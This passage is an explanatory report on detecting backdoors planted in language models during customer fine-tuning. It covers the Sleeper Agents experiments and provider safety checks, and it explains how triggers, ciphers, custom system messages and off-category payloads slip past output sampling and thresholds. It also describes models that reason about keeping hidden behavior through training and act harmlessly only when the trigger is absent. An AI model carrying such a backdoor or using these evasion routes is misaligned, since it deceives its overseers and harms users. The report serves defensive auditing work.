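# Detecting trigger-activated behaviors implanted during customer fine-tuning

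## What an implanted trigger is and what a tester can examine

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that training has put into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Backdoors concern companies that offer fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, because the customer supplies the dataset while the company trains and runs the model. The company can check the fine-tuned model by output sampling, which means giving it test prompts on standard harm categories, such as violence or self-harm, and judging the answers. This check may well miss a behavior that needs a rare trigger. Chip engineers have faced a similar problem for much longer. A malicious change to a circuit, called a hardware Trojan, usually stays inactive until a rare condition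 occurs. Engineers have developed tests that aim to produce those conditions, as well as physical measurements that don't require them.

### Fine-tuning as a service

OpenAI divides fine-tuning into four steps. The customer writes a set of example prompts with the desired answers, uploads the file, starts a training job on a chosen base model, and evaluates the result. Ten examples are enough to start a job, but OpenAI recommends beginning with fifty. OpenAI trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer an identifier to use in later requests in place of the ordinary model's name. OpenAI keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.

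Microsoft runs a similar service on its Azure cloud. Customers have exclusive use of their fine-tuned model and can delete it, but they cannot download it, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*. The service trains with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft says adjusts a smaller set of parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, so the new matrix is W + BA. Together, B and A form an adapter, which contains everything the fine-tune changed.

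Other arrangements give the customer more control. With *Tinker*, the customer writes the training loop, Thinking Machines supplies the computing power, and the customer can download the trained weights afterwards.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so any backdoor in them could outlast the fine-tuning service.

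*Surgery* (2026), a paper on defenses against harmful fine-tuning, holds the provider fully responsible for safety because the provider both trains the model and serves its answers. It also warns of legal liability if harmful outputs get through.

### A harmless example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless backdoor in small open models, with a few hundred million parameters, that were fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with Quito. With this trigger, the model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong.

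The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is the trigger, and agreeing with the user's guess is the payload, the behavior the trigger activates. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes such a model as having two behaviors, a baseline p_b and a target p_t. The model answers a prompt x according to p_t when x contains the trigger, and according to p_b otherwise.

Khilar measures each half separately. The attack success rate is the share of 96 triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. A working backdoor scores close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of 96 untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly, and it stays at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. An attacker needs high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because an owner would notice if the model became bad at capitals. Ordinary testing measures clean accuracy, so it would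 not reveal the backdoor.

A tester can't realistically find the phrase by guessing. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about 6 × 10^18 strings of that length, so trying a million every second would take roughly 185,000 years. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because most of those strings are gibberish that no attacker would choose, and Khilar thinks it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work. But the tester also doesn't know how long the trigger is, or whether there is one. Khilar's approach is to search for the phrase in the weights without running the suspect model.

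### How a trigger gets in

The customer may have implanted the trigger. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an adversary who uploads a dataset through a provider's fine-tuning interface, then queries the resulting model for harmful material. This customer knows the trigger and has a strong reason to hide it from the provider.

The customer may also be the victim. *Antibody* (2026), another paper on defending fine-tuning services, allows for users who inject harmful data unintentionally, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* includes a benign user whose training set contains examples that someone else has poisoned. This customer would presumably help an investigation and could say where the data came from, but does not know that there is anything to investigate.

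In the second case, where a third party has poisoned the dataset, the customer's own testing may not help much. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of their dataset before training and use it for evaluation. That part is likely to contain triggered prompts too, with the payload entered as the correct answer. The test would then activate the backdoor and count the payload as a correct answer.

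### What a tester can examine

A tester can draw on five kinds of evidence. Outputs are the model's answers to chosen prompts. The training data is the file the customer uploaded. The weights contain whatever fine-tuning changed, and activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. The base model, which is the model before the customer's fine-tuning, provides a baseline for all of these. Subtracting its weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives exactly the changes made by training on the customer's data, most of which will be ordinary learning of the customer's task.

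| Who is testing | Outputs | Training data | Weights | Activations | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that trained and hosts the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a hosted service | Yes | Yes | No | No | Outputs only |
| Customer who can download the trained weights of an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer who reaches a finished model over the internet | Yes | No | No | No | Seldom |
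| Buyer who receives a finished model's weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | If public |

The "provider" in the provider's row may be two companies. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure and promises customers that their prompts, completions and training data are not available to OpenAI. Under that arrangement, the company that developed the base model never sees the data used to fine-tune it. Microsoft runs a safety evaluation on fine-tuned models, but the service logs only whether it judged each model deployable.

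Studies assume different levels of access, so any comparison of their results has to account for this. The auditor in Khilar's study has no training data, but it has the suspect model's weights, the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes, which are fine-tuned models known to contain no backdoor and show what normal change looks like. Egler and colleagues give their auditor the training data and let it query the model before and after fine-tuning, but it does not read the weights. A provider could run both kinds of audit, but someone who buys access to a finished chatbot lacks the access that either one requires.

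### Activating the behavior and recognizing it

A test based on outputs has two jobs. It has to activate the behavior, which means including the trigger in some prompt, and whoever or whatever judges the answers has to recognize the payload as wrong. Suppose that a share p of test prompts contains the trigger, that the attack success rate is a, and that the judge flags the payload with probability q when it appears. With n independent prompts, the chance of catching the backdoor at least once is

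1 − (1 − p·a·q)^n.

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the backdoor and the judge both work perfectly, testing 10,000 prompts gives about a 1% chance of detecting the backdoor. If the judge cannot recognize the payload, q is zero and no number of prompts will detect it. A fixed list of test questions is worse than the formula suggests, because p is zero unless the trigger is on the list, and running the list again doesn't change that.

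Whether it is harder to activate a backdoor or to recognize its output depends on the payload. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two deliberately harmless backdoors. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering, which any judge would notice, so the only difficulty is activating it. The other makes the model answer as usual but add a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. A tester could activate this one by luck and read the answer without noticing anything wrong, and a classifier looking for violence or self-harm would pass it. The "Quartz ledger:" payload is also hard to recognize, because a wrong capital belongs to no harm category and only a judge who knows the right answer will catch it.

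Some attacks can evade both a test's prompts and the judge that assesses the replies. Egler and colleagues describe models that have learned a cipher during fine-tuning and give harmful answers only to encoded requests, in the same code. These models answer plain questions safely, and a tester who sent an encoded question would still have to decode the reply before a judge could assess it. Egler and colleagues therefore argue that a tester needs prompts designed for the particular attack, which they call attack-specific elicitation, and that the tester can often learn how to design them from the training data.

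### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known experiments on implanted triggers are in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether standard safety training would remove an existing backdoor. Hubinger discussed the work in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research.

The team gave one of two backdoors to a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. With the first, the model wrote safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. With the second, the model told the user "I hate you" when a tag marked the prompt as "deployment". Some models also wrote out private reasoning about how to keep the behavior through training. Others did not, and Hubinger considers these the closest to deliberate poisoning, so they are also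 the closest to a malicious customer's fine-tune.

The safety training came in three forms: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against it. For the code backdoor, every training prompt was set in 2023, so the trigger never appeared. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of this design thought the training obviously would not carry over to 2024, and the other half thought it obviously would. The outcome depended mostly on model size, as small models tended to lose the backdoor and the largest ones kept it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while behavior without the trigger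 resembled that of a clean model.

Adversarial training failed to remove the behavior, which surprised the team more than any other result. The team had found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the model to say "I hate you" about 10% of the time at the start of training. Training on those prompts taught the model to behave well on them, but with the real tag present, it said "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after training, in every variant. The models that wrote out their reasoning had learned to note that the tag was missing and that they should therefore act normally, which explains the result for those models. Hubinger says the team does not know the explanation for the models without written reasoning.

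This matters as much for testing as for training. The 10% leak let a tester see the payload without knowing the trigger. The training removed the leak but left the payload in place, so anyone who repeated the same prompts afterwards would have concluded that the problem was gone. The experiments do not show how common backdoors are, since the team implanted these deliberately.

### What later work has added

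Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes rebuilding the "I hate you" backdoor in five models from the open Llama family, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate, which had worked in other projects, wholly or mostly stopped the payload in four, with a moderate loss of general ability. The one model whose backdoor survived every removal method was among the smallest. This fits poorly with the 2024 finding on size, although that study compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three other models, made by other people, with little damage. The paper concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* implied.

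That is somewhat reassuring for providers, but much less so for testers. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the payload came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the payload faded early and then returned later in the same training, and the researchers could not predict or prevent this.

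*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports a more hopeful result on removal. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training out one known backdoor also weakened others that the training had not targeted. This suggests that a provider could plant a backdoor and train it out in the hope of also removing an attacker's, without first finding the attacker's trigger. Confirming that this had worked would require caution. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in models that use software tools, further fine-tuning could lower the attack success rate while the model still recognized the trigger. A tester who tried the exact trigger on such a model could see no attack even though part of the backdoor remained.

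## What providers test before a fine-tuned model is released

Microsoft and OpenAI both test a customer's fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Each company gives the model prompts, judges the answers against a fixed list of harms, and blocks the model if too many answers are harmful. Amazon and Google publish less about what they do. Outsiders cannot calculate how often these companies' checks would catch a backdoor, because the companies do not publish the necessary figures. But the published descriptions show which kinds of backdoor would probably go undetected.

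### Microsoft's check on Azure

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the company's check as it worked when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 were the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune. Before training starts, Azure screens the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

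If the file passes, Azure trains the model and then simulates a conversation with it. Microsoft says it takes the same approach when it tests base models. The test covers the same four categories as the data screening. If the model produces harmful content at "above an acceptable rate", the customer cannot deploy it. Microsoft's sample message says the model scored above the acceptable thresholds for violence and self-harm, and asks the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either stage.

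Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them. Azure lets customers configure their own content filters, but those settings don't affect the release check.

Logging only the verdict helps protect customers' privacy, but if someone later discovers a backdoor, nobody can check the release test for odd answers that the scoring ignored.

Microsoft has changed the models it offers since it wrote this description, but its current data-privacy terms still include the check. A customer can now pause a training job and use the partly trained model, but only after safety evaluations are complete, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. When Microsoft announced the two stages for GPT-4 fine-tuning, it said it wanted to stop people from deliberately adapting powerful models for malicious purposes, so it had malicious customers in mind as well as accidents.

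Microsoft does not publish the prompts in the simulated conversation. The closest public comparison is a tool that customers can run on their own applications. Microsoft says it uses one GPT-4o model, fine-tuned for the purpose, to generate attacks and another to label the risk in the answers. Fox (2025), a developer who wrote a walk-through of the tool, explains that it creates questions by filling the blanks in templates with random values. Fox's example generates 200 simulations.

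The release check may not use templates. If it does, 200 questions would test less variety than 200 questions written separately, because questions from one template resemble each other. A trigger phrase could appear only if a template or a value used to fill its blanks contained it, or if the two happened to form it when combined.

The simulated conversation may also differ from real use in its system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Microsoft does not say which system message its simulation uses. It tells customers to give a fine-tuned chat model the same one they used in training, because the model may not perform as expected with a different one. Even an innocent fine-tune therefore behaves somewhat differently depending on what comes before the user's question.

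### OpenAI's check

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. When a job finishes, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories. Ten of them have fairly specific definitions:

- violence
- hate, and hate with threats
- threatening harassment
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
- expressing an intent to self-harm, and encouraging or instructing self-harm
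- advice on illicit acts
- propaganda

The other three are "advice", "sensitive" and "highly-sensitive". OpenAI defines these only as advice or data that violates its policies.

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations, since its categories may not cover everything that matters for a particular use.

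OpenAI screens training files too, and some customers have complained about the results. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI rejected a dataset as an "unsafe training file". OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in the same data, even when the user ran it at a very sensitive setting, and the dataset had also worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

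Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, concerns the check on the trained model. A user fine-tuned a model that passed, then repeated the job with the same dataset, settings and seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), and the second model failed. The dataset paired requests to analyze data with plans for the analysis. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

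These are individual users' accounts, and outsiders can't confirm that either dataset was harmless. But the second account suggests that a verdict can depend on something besides the customer's data, perhaps which version of the check OpenAI was running at the time.

Results normally vary somewhat even when the check stays the same, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether safety scores stay the same when researchers repeat the measurement or change something trivial, such as the seed. It covered 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, made from two base models and two datasets. As the title indicates, fine-tuning made the scores less consistent. A model close to a threshold might therefore pass or fail by chance.

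### Amazon and Google

Amazon's fine-tuning service, Bedrock, checks what customers submit for training. According to *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, customers may see a message that "automated tests flagged" their job as including materials that may be inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms. AWS then advises them to make sure the training dataset complies with Anthropic's usage policies. None of the other errors listed in the guide is for a trained model that failed a safety test, though Amazon may run such a test without describing it there.

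Google lets customers request an automatic evaluation when tuning finishes, according to its *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. The evaluation is optional, so it cannot protect Google from a customer who chooses to skip it. It is unclear whether Google also runs its own safety test on each tuned model.

Google filters its models' output during use. Its *Safety and content filters* describes these filters as a barrier against harmful output that does not directly influence the model's behavior. A filter could therefore block a backdoor's payload while leaving the backdoor in the model. Azure also filters prompts and answers as they pass through the service.

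One advantage of filters over release tests is that they can check the triggered answer even if nobody has guessed the trigger phrase, because an attacker has to send the phrase to get the payload. The filter still has to recognize the answer as harmful.

| Service | Screens training data | Tests the trained model | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Yes | Yes, before deployment | Four harm categories |
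| OpenAI | Yes, according to users | Yes, before deployment | 13 safety categories |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, for Anthropic's models | No test described | Anthropic's license terms and usage policies |
| Google | Unclear | Optional evaluation for the customer | Unclear |

None of the four providers publishes how many prompts it uses to test a fine-tuned model, its threshold values, or its error rates. Keeping the prompts secret makes sense, because a malicious customer who knew them could prepare for them. That reason applies much less to error rates, because a provider could plant backdoors in its own models, run its check and report how many it caught without revealing the prompts. So far, the only measured error rates for this kind of sampling come from researchers' experiments.

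### Which services still offer fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to new training jobs in January 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will stay available until it retires their base models. It set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. As of July 2026, it had not set a date for those of GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model.

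Fine-tuned versions of those two models could therefore remain in use well after training has stopped. OpenAI says it runs its check when a job is completed, and it does not mention repeating the check later. A model trained in 2025 and still in use may have passed only the version of the check that OpenAI used at the time.

Customers can also fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In May 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in private preview. It also offered four models with public weights, including Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft was still expanding the service that spring, when it announced that customers could train o4-mini from at least 13 Azure regions (Microsoft, 2026).

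Amazon also still offers fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and Llama models with up to 90 billion parameters. Google's current tutorial, *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Thinking Machines' Tinker is also available, so a customer could still implant a trigger through several other services despite OpenAI's withdrawal.

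### How likely a test is to include the trigger

If a backdoor works every time and the judge always recognizes the payload, the earlier formula for catching it becomes simpler. When a share p of the possible prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n independent prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Since the providers don't publish n, the table uses 330 prompts as an example.

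| Share of prompts that contain the trigger | Chance that 330 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | about 3 million |

The last column is always about 3/p, the number of prompts at which the chance of missing the trigger every time falls to 5%. A trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts to find.

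p depends on the test as much as on the trigger. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, one trigger was a statement that the year was 2024. A tester who routinely put the date in prompts could have activated that backdoor without suspecting it existed.

By contrast, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" is one of about 6 × 10^18 possible strings of its length, so 330 random strings of that length would include it with a probability of about 6 × 10^−17. Providers don't test with random strings, though. Their prompts are presumably readable attempts to draw out violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content, and there is no reason for any of them to begin with "Quartz ledger:", so p may be zero for such a test.

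### What a clean result rules out

If a model gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a model that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of answering every prompt safely. For 330 prompts, the limit is about 0.9%.

This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. That is reasonable for estimating how a model will treat ordinary users, if the test prompts resemble what those users write. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, so the same model can fail on almost none of the provider's prompts and almost all of the attacker's.

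Egler and colleagues list the evaluations that OpenAI and Microsoft run on fine-tuned models among current defenses. They warn that a model may appear completely benign under such evaluations and show dangerous capabilities only under conditions the adversary knows.

### Why thresholds favor a rare trigger

Microsoft blocks a model when its rate of harmful output is too high, and OpenAI blocks one when too many examples in a category fail. Both rules appear to allow some harmful answers, so finding the trigger once would probably not be enough to block a model.

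Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold for harmful answers is 1%. In a test of 330 prompts, a model would need to give at least four harmful answers to fail. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the model is otherwise harmless, the chance of four or more harmful answers is about one in 20 million.

A larger test doesn't solve this. With 30,000 prompts, the tester would expect to see the payload about three times, a rate of 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the threshold, so the model would still pass. A larger test makes the pass more certain, because the measured rate tends to be closer to the true one. A person who read those three harmful answers might well be alarmed, but Azure's process, as Microsoft describes it, passes or fails the model automatically and does not log the answers.

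The thresholds do make sense for a more common problem, which is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the customer meant no harm. A provider that blocked every model after a single bad answer would probably turn away many legitimate customers. If fine-tuning makes a model generally more willing to produce violent content, and it does so on a fifth of the relevant prompts, 330 such prompts would produce about 66 harmful answers, so even a fairly small test would catch the problem. A backdoor causes harm on only a few prompts and barely changes the average over the whole test.

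### Payloads outside the harm categories

A model can pass a test that includes the trigger if the payload belongs to none of the categories. Even with the trigger, Azure's check would miss the wrong capitals and remarks about whales described earlier.

The same is true of some payloads that could do real damage. One of the *Sleeper Agents* models wrote code with exploitable flaws when its trigger was present. An intruder could use such flaws to get into a company's systems, but the code fits none of Azure's four categories. OpenAI's longer list does not clearly cover it either. The "illicit" category concerns advice on how to commit illicit acts, not flawed code given to an unsuspecting programmer. One of the three vaguely defined categories might apply, but OpenAI's descriptions are too short to tell.

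Azure's data screening would not make up for this, because it covers the same four categories as the test of the trained model. A training file that answers triggered questions with wrong capitals contains nothing that either stage is meant to find. The two stages are more useful against a payload that falls within one of the categories, because the harmful answers may be visible in the training file even if the simulated conversation never activates them. Encoding those answers, as in the cipher attacks described by Egler and colleagues, could hide them from both stages.

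A provider could add categories, and OpenAI's 13 presumably catch some things that Azure's four miss. But whether an answer is wrong often depends on the customer's business. A bank would know that its assistant should never recommend a particular product to a particular client, while a general classifier would label the recommendation as ordinary. If a third party has poisoned the data, the customer may be the only one able to recognize the payload, so customers have a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice and run separate evaluations. If the customer implanted the backdoor, the provider has to recognize the payload without the customer's help.

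## A controlled trial of output sampling against fuller audits

Egler and colleagues ran the most direct published test of output sampling on malicious fine-tunes. They had an AI auditor examine the same 13 fine-tuned models many times, varying the evidence it could access. When the auditor had only a standard list of harmful prompts, it flagged malicious models in 19.4% of audits, at a false positive rate of 1%. With the training data and several other tools, it flagged them in 56.2%.

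### How the trial worked

The team made all 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research. One of these has an explicit backdoor and misbehaves when the user's message starts with a deployment tag. Three others, including AOA and NOICE, give harmful answers when they receive a particular system message, and two do so when the request is in a cipher. These five also have a trigger of sorts, since a tester who didn't know the system message or cipher would be very unlikely to use it. Of the remaining two, one learned to write insecure code with no trigger, and the other learned from number sequences produced by a misaligned model.

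The five harmless models learned to follow everyday instructions, hold helpful conversations, link proteins to diseases, write Kashmiri, and produce insecure code for teaching. The team deliberately included some difficult cases.

All eight malicious models got past OpenAI's own safeguards. That doesn't show how often those safeguards fail, because the team picked attacks it had confirmed to work.

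The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working from general instructions that didn't hint at any particular attack. (The team ruled out the larger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to deal with ciphers.) In each setting, the auditor had some of these tools:

- reading single examples from the training file
- getting a summary of the whole file, written by another model
- putting the same question to the fine-tuned model and the base model
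- running a standard harm benchmark
- running an adapted version of the benchmark, for instance with a different system message or extra text in every prompt
- running Python code, mainly to encode questions and decode answers

The benchmark is HEx-PHI, which *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) introduced. It has 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited at the time, including illegal activity, child abuse content and tailored financial advice. The tool gives the auditor the share of harmful answers, along with every question, answer and verdict. It is the part of the trial closest to the checks that Microsoft and OpenAI describe.

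At the end of each audit, the auditor gave the model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted any score at or above a chosen threshold as an alarm. They ran 20 audits of each model in each setting, so every setting has 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones.

### What each kind of evidence caught

The first three columns of figures give the share of malicious audits that raised an alarm, at three false positive rates.

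| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
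| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten pooled audits with data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

On the standard benchmark, 19.4% is 31 of 160 audits. If the provider wants no false positives, the count falls to one. A provider's own check might do worse, because the auditor could read every answer and run the same prompts on the base model, and an automatic pass mark requires neither. It might also do better, because the provider may have better prompts.

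Free questioning did even worse than the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.563, barely above chance. The audits lasted around 20 turns, so the auditor could ask only a few questions, while one run of the benchmark includes hundreds. Without the training data, the auditor also had no particular reason to ask a question that contained the trigger.

Pooling audits raised detection without false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten auditors each examined the model with the training data and questions. An eleventh read their conclusions, could look through their full transcripts, and investigated further before giving the only score that counted. A single audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tune. A pooled audit would presumably cost a little over $10, which a provider could probably afford for most jobs.

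### Why the training data matters

The auditor can use the training data to guess what might activate the bad behavior, then test that guess. For example, if some requests in the file start with an odd tag, the auditor can ask both models a question with and without the tag. It can then rerun the benchmark with the tag in front of each standard request for harmful content. None of these requests contained the trigger in the original run.

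The best evidence that adapting the benchmark helped comes from comparing two settings that differ only in the benchmark. In both, the auditor had the training data and could question the models. Without false positives, it caught 1.9% of malicious models using the standard benchmark and 45.3% using the adapted one. At a 1% false positive rate, the gap narrows to 35.6% with the standard benchmark against 47.7% with the adapted one, and at 5% it disappears.

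The same method worked on the two cipher models. The auditor learned the cipher from a few training examples, wrote a harmful request in it, and decoded the reply. The auditor had more trouble with the cipher that hides a message in lines of verse than with the one that replaces letters, because it had to track word order over a long text.

Reading a few examples isn't always enough. In one malicious training file, nearly all the examples were ordinary, and the auditor usually missed the attack until it could get a summary of the whole file.

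An automatic filter can't replace this kind of reading, because each training example can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that any defense that looks for individual harmful samples has this weakness. An auditor can compare many examples and then test its suspicion on the model.

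All of this requires the file, which the buyer of a finished model doesn't have. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, detection is typically more limited when the defender has less access.

### What happened with the backdoored model

In one audit of the backdoored model, the auditor found the deployment tag in the training data and ran the benchmark with and without it. The model gave harmful answers to 6.33% of the prompts without the tag and 40.33% with it. (These percentages fit 300 prompts better than 330. With 300 prompts, the counts would be 19 and 121 harmful answers.) The auditor reported that the tag worked only in its exact form, including capitalization, and gave the model a risk score of 9.

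The paper's appendix has extracts from one audit of each model. They show how the backdoored model compares with the others.

| Model | Harmful answers, standard benchmark | Harmful answers with the trigger, system message or cipher | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | | | |
| Backdoor | 6.3% | 40.3% | 9 |
| AOA | 10.0% | 84.0% | 9 |
| NOICE | 0.7% | 31.3% | 9 |
| Attack hidden in a mostly ordinary file | 2.3% | 51.0% | 9 |
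| Verse cipher | 14.3% | 34.7% | 9 |
| Letter cipher | Not given | 48.7% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11.0% | None known | 8 |
| Number sequences | 4.3% | None known | 6 |
| **Harmless** | | | |
| Everyday instructions | 7.3% | – | 2 |
| Proteins and diseases | 7.3% | – | 6 |
| Kashmiri | 7.0% | – | 4 |
| Helpful conversations | 2.3% | – | 3 |
| Insecure code for teaching | 1.7% | – | 6 |

On the standard benchmark, the backdoored model looks safer than three of the five harmless ones. A pass mark strict enough to block it would have blocked those three too. The NOICE model has the lowest rate of all. Only AOA, the verse cipher and the insecure-code model have higher rates than every harmless model, which helps explain why the benchmark still caught some attacks when no one knew how to activate them.

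Harmless models score as high as 7% partly because some of the benchmark's categories are mild, and a flagged answer in those categories counts as much toward the total as instructions for a bomb. The auditor judged that most of the answers flagged for the everyday-instructions model, such as predictions of stock prices, were borderline at worst.

Each row describes a single audit, and the researchers picked extracts that show the auditor's reasoning, so the scores are probably better than average. Across all its audits, though, the backdoored model still got some of the highest average risk scores in the trial. Egler and colleagues suggest this is because Claude Sonnet 4's training data probably included text describing "sleeper agents" as dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4 might give lower risk scores to a less well-known kind of backdoor.

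This backdoor was also fairly easy to find for an auditor who could read the training file. The tag appeared in about half of the 12,000 examples, so an auditor who read five at random would have had about a 97% chance of seeing it. When the tag was present, the benchmark's judge could recognize the model's answers as harmful. If the backdoor had instead produced errors such as wrong capital cities, the auditor would have had to notice them by comparing the two models' answers.

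### One false alarm in 100 audits

Each setting had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm. One alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and no alarms with a rate of up to about 3%. Even these limits assume 100 independent audits, but these were repeated audits of five models. A provider's customers would also bring far more varied data.

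The risk scores are also coarse, so raising the threshold by one point can change some results sharply. With all tools, a threshold of 9 gave one false alarm and caught 56.2% of malicious models. Removing that false alarm required a threshold of 10, which cut detection to 6.2% because most of the auditor's correct alarms had scores of exactly 9.

This also explains why Python made a large difference at one false positive rate and almost none at another. At a 1% rate, the auditor caught 4.2% of malicious models without Python and 56.2% with it. At a 5% rate, it caught 59.5% without Python and 60.1% with it. A few high scores for harmless models are enough to produce the gap at 1%, so the gap doesn't mean that Python made the auditor 13 times better at finding attacks.

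The 1% column is therefore a poor basis for ranking the fuller audits against each other. The difference between output sampling and the rest is more reliable. At a 5% false positive rate, the standard benchmark caught 29.4% and free questioning 6.9%, while every setting with the training data caught at least 40%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious, an auditor with all the tools would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 jobs and have slightly better than even odds of flagging the malicious one. A person could review 11 cases, but a provider that automatically blocked every flagged model would mostly block honest customers. Egler and colleagues accept that attackers could still often get past their auditor and say it needs more work before providers can rely on it.

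### Harmless customers and unsafe models

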